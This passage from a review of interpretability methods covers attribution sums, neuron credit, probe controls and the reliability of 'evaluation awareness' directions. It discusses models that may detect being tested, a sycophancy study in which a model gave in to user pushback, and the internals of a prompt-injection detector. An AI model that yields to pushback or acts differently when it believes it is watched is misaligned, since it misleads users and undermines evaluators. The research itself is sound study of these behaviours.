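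The paper's headline figure, that sixty percent of a class flip passes through the readers, is not comparable with the −0.36 in the table because it comes from prompts with six labelled sentences instead of twelve and covers only twenty selected heads. In that experiment, with rare words as labels, copying the twenty heads' outputs moved the margin by −1.08 out of −1.80 nats. The researchers then held the inputs to the attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers at their original values, so that these components could not respond to the change, and the effect shrank to −0.39. The twenty heads thus carry 60 percent of this flip and write about 22 percent of it directly to the logits.

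The researchers ran two further experiments to test whether the credits predict the effects of changing components. The credits led them to expect that removing the seven copier heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. They considered the result weak support for this prediction, because the margin fell by only 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24.

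The other experiment tested whether a few amplified readers could replace the rest, as they should if the model needs many readers only because each one writes so little. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin, by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels. But removing the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the three recovered only about half of that loss. Multiplying their output by eight made things worse. The other readers apparently carry information that these three lack, and the size of a reader's credit doesn't show this.

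### Keeping only the named parts

A harder test of whether the parts reproduce the whole keeps only the heads in the proposed circuit and replaces the output of every other head at the final position. With 79 heads kept, Qwen lost 0.47 of its 1.14-nat margin on rare-word labels, while keeping a random set of about the same size lost 0.98. The paper later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. With all 189 kept, the margin on the rare-word prompts was 1.26 nats higher than in the full model, because many of the replaced heads had been lowering it.

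This test, unlike the sum check, can fail even when the software records every output correctly, and its result depends heavily on the replacement values. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than random heads. In another early version, the replacements came from the same sentences under a different pair of labels, which passed the correct mapping back to the model. With arbitrary symbols as labels, the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 nats above the full model because of that mistake, and 0.28 nats below it after the correction.

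Some checks would pass on any transformer, even an untrained one. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the right answer and moves Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. The researchers reproduced this change exactly by copying the keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original run. Keys determine how strongly other positions attend to a token, and values determine what they copy from it. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so with those keys and values replaced at every layer, every other position must compute exactly what it computes in the swapped prompt. The researchers therefore treat the match as a test of their code. Patching only some layers is more informative. In SmolLM3, copying keys and values in layers 21–29 alone produced −2.94 nats of the −5.55-nat change.

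### Rounding errors and measurement errors

A sum check can be far more precise than 0.045 nats. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studies how models represent whether a statement is true, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Before crediting attention and MLPs with parts of that representation, the software checks that their outputs account for the change in the residual stream across each layer:

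relative error = |attention output + MLP output − change in the stream| / |change in the stream|

The median error was about 10⁻⁷, or one part in ten million. This is roughly the precision limit of float32, the 32-bit format used for the check.

In lower precision, the check can fail even when the recordings are right. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 1,000 before a layer and 1,001 after it. Near 1,000, bfloat16 stores numbers in steps of 4, so both values become 1,000 and the recorded change is zero. If the layer's components added 1, their sum no longer matches that change. The in-context learning check could use bfloat16 because it compared two totals. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers makes the rounding error much larger relative to the result.

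Vicidomini reports the median because a harmless rounding error can make the maximum huge when a layer adds almost nothing and the denominator is close to zero, as happened in one layer. But the median can hide real errors. If the software recorded three layers of a 28-layer model wrongly, the median would stay near 10⁻⁷. Also reporting the share of cases above some tolerance would help reveal such errors.

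The check revealed a serious mistake on Gemma-2. Most models add the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs directly to the residual stream, but Gemma-2 first applies an extra normalisation step to each output. Recording the outputs before that step gave a median relative error of 0.94, and recording them after it reduced the error to 8 × 10⁻⁸. The mistake is easy to make because the code for Llama and Qwen uses the name of one of these extra steps for a normalisation that comes before the MLP.

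### Opposing contributions

Credits can also explain a change between two prompts. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, score each MLP neuron by its signed importance:

Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

The coupling cₙ is the dot product of neuron n's fixed output vector and the direction separating two groups of output tokens. It depends only on the model's weights. Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, so the method needs only two ordinary runs per prompt. In a test for sycophancy, for instance, one prompt has a correct premise and the other an incorrect one, and the output groups are "No" and "Yes".

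The coupling matters because a neuron can react strongly without affecting the answer. Take three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Coupling | Change | Signed importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| B | −0.5 | +2 | −1.0 |
| C | +0.01 | +5 | +0.05 |

Ranking by the size of the change puts C first, although it barely affects the answer, and gives A and B the same rank, which hides the fact that they cancel each other out. Liu and colleagues found that removing fifty neurons chosen by the size of the change had less effect than removing ten, because the larger group included neurons that pushed in opposite directions.

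But their final ranking doesn't use the sign either. It takes the root mean square of cₙ × Δaₙ over the prompts, which is never negative, so A and B would still tie. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from weighting neurons by their coupling, which moves C down the list. The sign of the coupling can still be used afterwards to sort the selected neurons into opposing groups.

For sycophancy, removing the fifty top-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the difference between the two output groups by 80 percent. It is less clear what those neurons do, because a false premise changes both the facts in the prompt and the social pressure on the model, and the neurons responded to both. In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, removing twenty neurons reduced how often the model gave in to a user's pushback from 36.7 percent to zero on a set of 30 questions, but it also made the model less likely to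 correct errors in a single exchange. The researchers describe the neurons as a second-guessing circuit, which fits the evidence better than calling them sycophancy neurons.

Adding up neurons' effects also assumes that removing one does not change what another contributes. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing neurons singly and in pairs:

violation = |effect of removing both − sum of the two separate effects| / |effect of removing both|

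The tests covered 105 pairs across four models. In Qwen3-4B, the mean violation was 0.022 for neurons with measurable individual effects. This is plausible for neurons in the same layer, which compute their outputs independently from the same input. Neurons in different layers can interact, because the output of an earlier neuron can affect the input to a later one.

Even if neurons' effects are nearly additive in pairs, the effects of fifty neurons together may not be. Suppose each neuron has an effect of 1 and each pair departs from additivity by 0.044, or 2.2 percent of the pair's combined effect. If the departures for all 1,225 pairs had the same sign, they would total about 54, more than the fifty separate effects combined. Liu and colleagues report that interactions among the highest-ranked neurons did not reinforce one another in this way. They also acknowledge that the test can't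 cover behaviours spread over so many neurons that each one's effect disappears in the noise.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures cancellation across a whole model by writing the logit of the predicted token as a signed sum over MLP neurons and attention channels (single coordinates within a head). In eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net. For a net of 1, the contributions would total +8 in favour and −7 against, and their absolute values would sum to 15.

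The number of components that seem to matter depends on the denominator. Explaining 90 percent of the absolute total means explaining 13.5 of those 15 units, and by this measure a single prediction depends on 3,000 to 200,000 components. Explaining 90 percent of the net requires only 0.9 units, which a few large positive contributions can supply. In the main model, which Oskin trained for the study, 53 components were enough to explain 90 percent of the net.

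The smaller number is easier to read, but it holds only if thousands of other contributions, which are much larger in total, continue to cancel. Switching components off gives better evidence that a small set is sufficient. In the same model, eight components were enough to produce the same token when every other neuron and attention channel at that position was set to zero. Eight randomly chosen components never produced it in 115 predictions.

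### Why late layers collect the credit

Direct credit leaves out effects through later layers, so it favours components near the end of the network, which write in the form that the output step reads. The copier heads in the in-context learning circuit are one example.

To study language choice in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, Liu and colleagues compared English and Chinese prompts, with common English words and Chinese characters as the two output groups. The fifty neurons with the highest importance were all in layers 32–35, but removing them did not change the output language. Even removing 200 produced no Chinese. Adding the direction that separates the two groups to the residual stream at layer 20 switched the output from English to Chinese on 99.1 percent of 580 prompts. The same intervention worked between layers 9 and 22 and failed from layer 24 onward.

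The model had apparently settled on a language by layer 32, and the highly ranked neurons reacted to that choice but weren't needed for it. It is uncertain how general this is, since the same switch failed in sixteen of the nineteen models tested. Still, the result shows that a method can give the most credit to neurons that come well after the stage where the outcome can still change.

One reason, according to Oskin, is that a vector written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight-tenths. Information in the middle layers is also mostly not in the coordinates that the output step uses. Oskin tested connections between mid-network components by comparing what one component writes with what the next one reads. When the first was described in output coordinates and the second in its own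 layer's coordinates, the correlation was −0.02, which suggested no connection. When both were described in the reading component's coordinates, the correlation was +0.28, and the connections beat a random control in 76 percent of cases. A near-zero direct credit for an early component is therefore weak evidence that it does little.

Combining direct credit with other measurements can strengthen the tilt toward late layers. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. They give each attention head an influence score:

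influence = Δ × C × α

Δ is the head's direct contribution toward the "injection" class over the "benign" one. C is the head's share of its layer's attention contribution, and α is that layer's share among all layers. Both C and α depend on how close each piece is to the vector it helps build.

Unlike direct credits, these products don't add up to the logit difference, so no sum check is available. They also count the size of a head's output more than once, since a head with a larger output usually has a larger Δ and a larger C. Doubling the output can therefore more than double the score. Very different heads can also get the same score. For example, 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 both equal 0.06, but the first head has a strong effect on the classes and a small share of its layer, while the second has a weaker effect and a larger share.

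The highest scores were mostly in the last two layers. Bouger and colleagues note that projecting earlier layers onto the final output direction is unreliable because the layers represent information differently. Their removal tests gave mixed results. They used 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks, and removed six heads at a time:

| Heads ranked by | Attacks missed after removing top heads for detected attacks | Attacks missed after removing top heads for benign prompts |
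|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 257 | 138 |
| Δ alone | 161 | 273 |
| C alone | 117 | 130 |

The figures count additional misses compared with the intact classifier. Ranking heads by the influence score identified the most important ones for detected attacks, but ranking by Δ alone identified heads with a larger effect in the other group. Removing the heads with the highest influence scores for benign prompts caused 138 more missed attacks and only nine more false alarms, so these heads seem to matter mainly for detecting attacks. The comparison also didn't include removing six randomly chosen heads, which would show how much damage removing any six would do.

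### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) divide the answer among features that are easier to interpret than the network's own components, which the methods above use. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a language model's MLPs using millions of features, of which only a few are active at a time. An attribution graph then shows how the input tokens influence these features and how the features influence one another and the output.

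When the best version of the imitation completely replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, it gave the same most likely next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers therefore include error nodes in the graph, which add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction. The researchers also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt.

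With these corrections, the adjusted model matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature equals the sum of its incoming credits. But the match would be just as exact if the imitation were terrible, since the error nodes can absorb a mistake of any size. More informative is how much of the graph depends on them. Two scores measure this, after the method has made all the credits into a node positive and scaled them to sum to 1:

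- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through features. A path that begins at an error node doesn't count.
- The **completeness score** is the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens and not from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and that the feature gets 75 percent of its own input from tokens and 25 percent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score weights the output node by 1 and the feature by 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for links that don't lead all the way back to the tokens.

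On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph from a simpler version, with a separate imitation for each layer, scored nearly the same for completeness (0.78) but much lower for replacement (0.37). Shrinking a graph to make it readable also lowers its scores, because deleted nodes count as errors. In another example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

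Even with its errors added back, the adjusted model can respond differently from the original when both are changed in the same way. The researchers made identical changes inside the two models and compared the effects one layer later. The cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and the differences grew in later layers. The two models may therefore use different mechanisms even when they match exactly on one prompt.

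Neither score measures how well a graph explains attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows strong links from the first "Sally" to the answer, which explains where the name came from. But it doesn't show why attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting part of the computation. No error node marks this gap, so a graph could score close to 1 on both measures despite it.

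The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this. On a request with scrambled spelling, by contrast, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, a problem the scores are designed to reveal.

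Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. The score that an attention head gives to a token, before softmax, is a product involving two vectors: one from the position doing the looking and one from the token being looked at. If each vector is a sum of features plus an error, the score splits into one term for every pair:

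attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (feature i at the looking position) · W · (feature j at the other token)

W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and the sum includes bias and error terms. In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" in these heads' attention calculation, the model predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads compensate when only a few change.

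These terms add up to the attention score as well, but they don't fully explain the attention pattern. Softmax sets each token's attention by its score relative to the others, so a token can get more attention because its own score is high or because the others' scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

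### An exact sum with an uncertain sign

In the truth-direction study, the parts added up almost perfectly, but the sign of a contribution depended on a choice the researcher made. To test whether an MLP pushes the residual stream toward the "true" or the "false" end of the truth direction, Vicidomini subtracted the MLP output's average projection on false sentences from its average on true ones, then divided by the spread of the projections.

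The answer depends on whether one fits the direction to the residual stream just after the MLP has written to it or just before:

| | Direction fitted after the MLP | Direction fitted before the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 15 | +0.57 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | +0.54 | −1.17 |

In the first column, the MLP appears to support the truth signal because its output is part of the data used to fit the direction, which pulls the direction toward that output. Fitting the direction beforehand reverses the sign of the MLP's contribution.

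Even the second column doesn't measure how much the MLP matters. In eighteen tests on six models, Vicidomini removed the part of the MLP's output that lay along the direction. This improved the separation of true from false statements later in the network by only 0.014 AUROC on average. In three of the models, removing the part at right angles to the direction had a larger effect, lowering AUROC by 0.021 to 0.033. That part has a projection of exactly zero, so it isn't counted, but later layers evidently used it. The identity check holds to one part in ten million for any direction, because the direction isn't part of the calculation. It confirms that the software recorded the outputs correctly, but doesn't show what the network does with them.

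## Chance baselines and repeated measurement

To show that a direction is related to a concept, a researcher needs to compare its score with that of a baseline that carries no information about the concept. The nominal chance level is an AUROC of 0.5, but uninformative directions often score higher because probes can memorise, researchers pick the best of many layers, and the two groups of prompts usually differ in length and format as well as in the concept. A score that beats a fair baseline should also stay about the same when someone repeats the measurement with different wording, which has proved harder to achieve.

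### Shuffled labels and selectivity

A probe may learn its task from the training examples instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and assigns it one of 45 categories, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category, so "table" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its category.

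selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2 percent of the random labels right, so using a simple probe doesn't rule out memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

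Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps with both tasks.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best possible model just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The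 paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels, which would imply that only the probe learned them. But activations do encode which word they belong to, and that is most of what this control requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to fit them.

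Selectivity remains a standard control. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. High selectivity can't show quite that much, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the property and everything that accompanies it. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is long, a harmfulness probe that detects only length will still be highly selective.

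A good control targets the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be detecting something besides position.

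### Randomised weights

Another control keeps the method and replaces the network. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image affected a classifier's output. They randomised the weights of whole networks and of single layers, and compared the maps before and after. A map that looks the same afterwards can't depend on what the network learned. The gradient of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes when random weights replace the learned ones. In a companion test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels.

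Some popular methods failed the test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and different networks had learned to classify different ones, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had learned to classify, and passed. With only one object in an image, good and bad methods may both outline it, which would explain why the original test made guided backpropagation look worse.

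The same control works for language models. A transformer with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn a lot from them. The score on such a network shows how much of a trained network's score comes from the text and the architecture rather than from training. Hewitt and Liang note that in earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, training the probe on fewer examples helped separate trained networks from random ones, presumably because memorising takes more examples than learning a general rule.

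### Random projections and text-only classifiers

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran three controls side by side, none with random weights. Their models read a story in which something goes wrong and judge how responsible each person is. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The researchers apply linear probes to the activation from which the model produces its verdict, to detect five considerations from psychology: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. Probe accuracy is the average of the success rates on "yes" and "no" cases, so chance is 50 percent even if one answer is more common.

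In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, the probes for intention and duty approached 90 percent accuracy. With shuffled training labels, accuracy stayed near 50 percent in all five models tested.

The second control replaces each activation with 64 random weighted sums of its coordinates. The original probes generally did better, but Yu and colleagues point out that this isn't a chance baseline. They drew the weights with a variance of 1/64, which on average preserves the squared distance between two activations, so groups that were far apart tend to stay apart and a probe can still separate them. Beating this control shows little more than that the full activation is easier to read than a compressed version.

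The text-only control, which is more demanding, trains a classifier on short character strings from the story's text, without using the language model. The probes beat this classifier at most layers of the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smaller ones, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Where a probe doesn't beat it, the simplest explanation is that the probe detects wording.

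Even in the larger models, the comparison slightly favours the probes. By the time a model gives its verdict, it has written out its reasoning and may have stated that the general didn't know about the workers. The probe can pick this up, but the text classifier sees only the story. This is a less likely explanation for the probes' scores, however, because they averaged 73.8 percent at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and 71.1 percent at the verdict. For the constructed stories, Yu and colleagues also tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising a familiar plot.

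### Thirty-six ways to describe a test

None of these controls changes the prompts that define the concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) varies them systematically for scores of evaluation awareness, the same kind of score that Heidari and colleagues built from sixteen pairs of prompts. Two earlier studies disagreed about how such scores change with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that they rise as models get larger, based on 15 models, while Manek (2026) found that they fall, based on 11.

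Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it is being tested and six ways of telling it that it is in ordinary use. Combining them gives 36 pairs. Every pair surrounds exactly the same task text, so any difference between the resulting directions comes from the framing. Each direction is a difference of means, and Noël judged it by how well it separated 400 other items, some labelled as tests and the rest as ordinary use. The score for a model is

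score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

If the AUROCs at three layers are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.62, their absolute distances from 0.5 are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.12, and the score is the largest of these, 0.19. Because the distances are absolute, a reversed ranking counts as much as a correct one. A model with more layers also has more chances to score well, since the score is the maximum across layers.

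The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. The three pairs use the same description of a test, in which an oversight team is monitoring the session, and differ only in the description of ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
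| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations use the logarithm of the parameter count. A researcher who happened to choose the first wording would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Both published correlations fall within this range.

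A correlation based on four points can easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 items into halves and computed each wording's trend in each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776. A standard formula adjusts this for the smaller number of items in each half, giving 2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874. Each wording therefore has a fairly stable trend of its own. Without this check, the reversals of sign would have been poor evidence, because pure noise would have an 83 percent chance of producing both signs for all six descriptions of a test.

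The pattern recurred in two other model families. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to nearly +1 across six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.84 to nearly +1 across four sizes of OLMo-2. The trend was positive for 67 percent of the wordings in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo-2, so a researcher using a single wording would find a negative trend about a third of the time in Qwen3 and a sixth of the time in OLMo-2.

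The directions also depend on the wording. In ten models from four families, directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. For different pairs, the cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task text was enough to recover a pair's direction at a cosine of 0.99. This stability comes partly from the design, because the same text appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels out. Manek's prompts vary more from item to item, and a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138. Resampling Noël's task texts would show that the direction is almost perfectly stable across texts, but not how much it depends on wording.

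A cosine of 0.37 between two directions is low for scoring individual prompts. If activations varied equally in every direction, projections onto the two directions would correlate at 0.37 across prompts, and one would account for only about 14 percent of the variance in the other. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual correlation could be higher or lower.

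### How many wordings a comparison needs

Noël analysed these scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on how they are taken. A student's essay mark, for instance, depends on the student, the topic and the marker. The theory estimates how much of the variance comes from each source and then predicts how reliable the measurement would be with more topics or more markers.

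When comparing models, the useful part is the variance between models, σ²ₘ. Three other sources can put the models in the wrong order. Different wordings may favour different models (σ²ₘw), different test items may do the same (σ²ₘᵢ), and there is leftover variation (σ²ᵣ). With k wordings and n items, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

A coefficient of 1 means the measured differences between models are entirely real, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.80. The formula leaves out the effect of a wording that raises every model's score equally, because that effect can't change the models' order.

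Suppose the four variances are 1 for the model, 20 for model by wording, 1 for model by item and 4 for the rest:

| Wordings | Items | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 20 + 1 + 4) | 0.04 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 20 + 0.01 + 0.04) | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) | 0.31 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.01 + 0.002) | 0.50 |

Using 100 times as many items barely helps, because the large term is divided only by the number of wordings. Reaching 0.80 with 100 items would take 84 wordings.

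The Qwen2.5 results look much like this invented case. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and the coefficient for one wording and one sample of items was 0.018. The model-by-wording variance was 13.4 times the model-by-item variance. Unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Manek's published scores for these four models span 0.102, while Noël's averages over the 36 wordings span only 0.023.

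It follows that no number of wordings would reliably rank these four models with the items Noël used. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough, and the OLMo-2 data give ten. The wordings also need to differ from one another. Noël's 36 pairs reuse the same twelve descriptions, so treating them as 36 independent wordings would overstate the coefficient for the full design, giving 0.629 instead of 0.257.

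Claims about a single model's score, such as "this model scores above 0.2", are even less reliable than rankings, because a wording that raises every model's score affects these claims but cancels out when models are compared. The corresponding coefficient for one wording was 0.014.

### Choices that papers leave out

Noël also wrote twelve versions of the software, all consistent with the published description of the method. They differed in details such as which layers the maximum covered, whether the average over tokens included blank ones, and whether long prompts were cut short. When Noël added the software version as a factor in the analysis, it accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than wording or any other component.

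At one point in the project, a file had kept its Windows-style line endings. These invisible characters changed how the model split the prompts into tokens and reversed the sign of one of the main results.

### What a meaningless direction scores

The 400 items are also easy to separate without a language model. A classifier using only counts of 725 words reached an AUROC of 0.993. The test items are artificial multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choice" and "would", and the ordinary ones are real user requests, with words such as "write" and "message". Unlike the directions, the classifier was trained on the labels, so comparing their scores isn't fair. But its result does show that any direction related to the format of a prompt will separate the two groups.

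Even a random direction does so to some extent. Let δ be the difference between the groups' average activations, Σ the matrix of scatter within the groups, and d the number of coordinates. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the averages is |δ|²/d on average, and the variance is tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the coordinates' variances. Dividing one by the other gives

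squared gap / variance ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

The number of coordinates cancels out of this ratio, which is large enough to matter when the groups differ in many coordinates at once. At a single layer, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.6 when reversed rankings were counted as correct. Choosing the best layer raises this further.

For the main control, Noël kept everything about the published method except its meaning. Manek's direction is the average of 204 differences aᵢ − bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are activations for two versions of the same question with the answer letter swapped. The control reverses a random selection of these differences before averaging:

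d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ chosen at random as +1 or −1

The texts, layers and averaging stay the same, but the direction no longer points consistently from ordinary use to testing. Noël repeated this 200 times for each of the four Qwen2.5 models, under each of two prompt formats in Manek's code. The average scores for the content-free directions ranged from 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 was lower than the content-free average in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

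Manek's code doesn't record which format produced the published numbers, and the choice affects which models pass the content-free control. The 0.5B model's published score of 0.211 is about two standard deviations above the content-free average in one format (0.148) but barely above it in the other (0.206). Three of the four models cleared the control by two standard deviations in exactly one format, and the fourth did so in neither.

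Noël ran the same kind of check on directions for refusal, which separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and found the same problem. Across evaluation awareness and refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat the control by two standard deviations.

One remedy is to subtract the content-free average from each score and divide by the content-free standard deviation. In a separate analysis of seven models, this raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models then had negative scores, which means their directions did worse than content-free ones. The corrected score partly measures how far a direction falls short of chance, which Noël calls "a stable property of the wrong thing". A score can therefore be fairly repeatable without measuring the concept it is named after.

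### Which published claims survived

Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rise with model size, and this result held after the one correction that Noël could apply. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances at a high score when only the best layer counts. Removing this advantage lowered the correlation with size only from +0.600 to +0.561. The stronger check with content-free directions has not been done, because it would require the original contrasting prompts and new runs of 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

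The evidence does not support Manek's claim that the best layer shifts in depth as models grow. The AUROC is nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the items, it typically moved across 26 percent of the network's depth, and in one case across 83 percent. The depth may still change with model size, but this method is too imprecise to tell.

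Changing only the wording produces both signs, which is enough to explain the disagreement about the sign. Wording might also explain why the smaller Qwen models scored surprisingly high in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues, who left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because of those scores. They suspected that the models had seen the test items in training. That should raise scores whatever the wording, but in Noël's data the small models outscored the large ones under exactly half of the 36 pairs. A high score under one wording is therefore poor evidence of contamination, though the models may still have seen the items.

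Noël's 0.8 percent figure for the model's share comes from only four models in one family. The share was 3.2 percent in Qwen3 and 13.1 percent in OLMo-2. In both cases it was still smaller than the model-by-wording share, so the order of the components seems more trustworthy than their size. Noël also wrote the wordings for the experiment rather than sampling them from those researchers use, and a less varied set would presumably have produced less variation. The study tests a way of measuring evaluation awareness. Models may well represent that they are being tested even if this score is a poor guide to it.

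### When one coordinate swamps the rest

Repeated measurement can also fail when one coordinate has a large share of all the variance in the activations, as in Gemma 3 models. The directions in *Don't Ask*, which stand for states such as happiness and boredom, can then depend heavily on dividing each coordinate by its variance. Without this division, the gap between happy and sad texts, or between the two poles of another state, vanished or changed sign over whole ranges of layers in those models.

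Suppose, for example, that an ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and is 2 units higher in happy texts than in sad ones, while a giant coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and no connection with happiness. With about 20 training texts per group, the giant coordinate's two averages might easily differ by 300 through chance alone. The plain difference of means is then (2, 300) before rescaling. On new texts, the ordinary coordinate separates the groups by 2 × 2 = 4, but the giant one adds noise with a standard deviation of 300 × 1,000 = 300,000, so whether happy texts score higher is a matter of chance.

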